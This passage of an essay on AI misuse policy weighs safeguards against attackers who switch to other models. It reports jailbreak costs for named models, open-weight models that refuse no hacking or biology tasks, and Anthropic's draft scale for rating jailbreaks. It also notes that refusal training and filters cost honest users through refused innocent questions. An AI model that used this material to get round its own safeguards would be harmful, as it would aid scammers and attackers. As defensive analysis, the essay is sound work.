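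None of these thresholds covers romance scams or fake nudes. Companies' ordinary rules usually forbid both, but a threshold commits a company to extra testing and stronger safeguards. That may partly explain why AISI's team needed five hours for biology and only ten minutes for other harms.

### When a refused attacker goes elsewhere

A safeguard prevents harm only if the attacker doesn't do the same damage with another tool. In July 2026 a hacker whom Fable 5 had refused could have used Grok 4.5 instead, which FAR.AI's tools could jailbreak for $24. FAR.AI argues that security therefore depends heavily on the weakest leading models that an attacker can access.

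Open-weight models make switching even easier. GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Developers can try to build protection into such models before releasing them. In October 2026 AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that further training might undo the effect.

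In the same month, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that debating who should have the strongest closed models has little point when free ones are so close behind. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June that organisations should prepare for attackers who have these abilities, and Uren agrees.

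His argument is strong if the aim is to keep an ability from attackers for good. But a few months' delay can prevent a lot of harm if defenders use the time. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI worries about the shrinking gap because it leaves defenders less time to prepare.

Six months is probably enough time for a web browser maker to find flaws with a strong model, fix them and send the updates to users automatically. A company with a competent security team can also do a lot in that time. A small hospital with old equipment may not manage it, and a firm that never updates its firewall won't be any safer however long it has. If a developer holds a model back for three months while defenders use it, and open-weight models catch up six months after its release, the defenders get nine months.

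The delay before free models catch up gives scam victims almost no protection, because free models can already write and translate well enough for scams. The estimates for hacking don't apply directly to biology, because a novice who gets an equally good free model six months later would still have to do the laboratory work.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks accounts for substitution by measuring how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been severe, but it would score zero today because every security scanner can detect the flaw. Another part of the score measures how much skill with AI models a person needs to use the jailbreak, so the scale treats domain skill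 and evasion skill separately.

### Where to spend next

A provider should spend its next unit of money or effort on the defence that will prevent the most expected harm, after subtracting the harm that attackers go on to do by other means. It should also count any trouble a defence causes honest users against that defence. The figures below are invented.

| | Harm blocked | Harm moved elsewhere | Harm prevented | Cost | Prevented per unit of cost |
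|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit on editing photos of real people** | 300 | 60 | 240 | 10 | 24 |
| **Stricter hacking filter** | 800 | 400 | 400 | 40 | 10 |
| **Filter on suspicious translations** | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 50 | 1 |

The translation filter is the worst choice, because nearly all the scammers switch to a free model and their victims lose almost as much money as before. A company that counted only the misuse of its own products would still choose this filter first, because it blocks the most harm there and the company would report a large fall in fraud.

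The limit on photos should come first, followed by the hacking filter, because a second limit on photos would probably add little once most casual users had stopped. For a possible catastrophe, nobody can fill in the first column with confidence, so the provider has to ask instead how likely the attack would need to be.

The four views lead to different first choices of defence. People who worry most about unskilled attackers would fund refusal training and quick repairs when a jailbreak appears online. Those who worry most about skilled attackers would fund expert testing, restricted access and delayed release. People who think most harm comes from everyday misuse would start by limiting image tools and finding accounts that run scams. And people who think skill no longer identifies dangerous users would look for accounts that let a model break into one system after another by itself.

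People who hold these different views should still agree on several defences. A limit like the one on Grok is worth having because its drawbacks are so small. Monitoring whole accounts can expose a scammer, a beginner with an agent framework or a state group. Faster security updates help against everyone who relies on known flaws. The views differ most over measures such as Anthropic's wide safety margin, which inconveniences many honest programmers to prevent a few serious attacks. That trade-off is worthwhile if those attacks would be catastrophic and the attackers have no equally good model to turn to, but otherwise it probably isn't.

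| Defence | Works best against | Does little against | Main cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusal training** | Ordinary users and beginners | People with a working jailbreak or a harmless-looking request | Refusals of innocent questions |
| **Filters** | Beginners, and experts with only a few hours | Skilled teams with plenty of time, and most scammers | Interrupted programming and security work |
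| **Monitoring and bans** | Scammers and others who keep using one account | People with many accounts or stolen keys | Less privacy, and some mistaken bans |
| **Identity checks and trusted access** | Beginners and many criminals | States and professionals with genuine credentials | Exclusion of capable people without credentials |
| **Delayed release** | Everyone, for a few months | Anyone who can use a rival model that has caught up | A longer wait for better models |
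| **Product limits** | Ordinary users | Specialist services and their customers | Loss of a few features |
| **Protection of likely victims** | Anyone who relies on known flaws, adverts or bank transfers | Attackers with flaws that nobody else knows about | Extra login steps and delayed payments |
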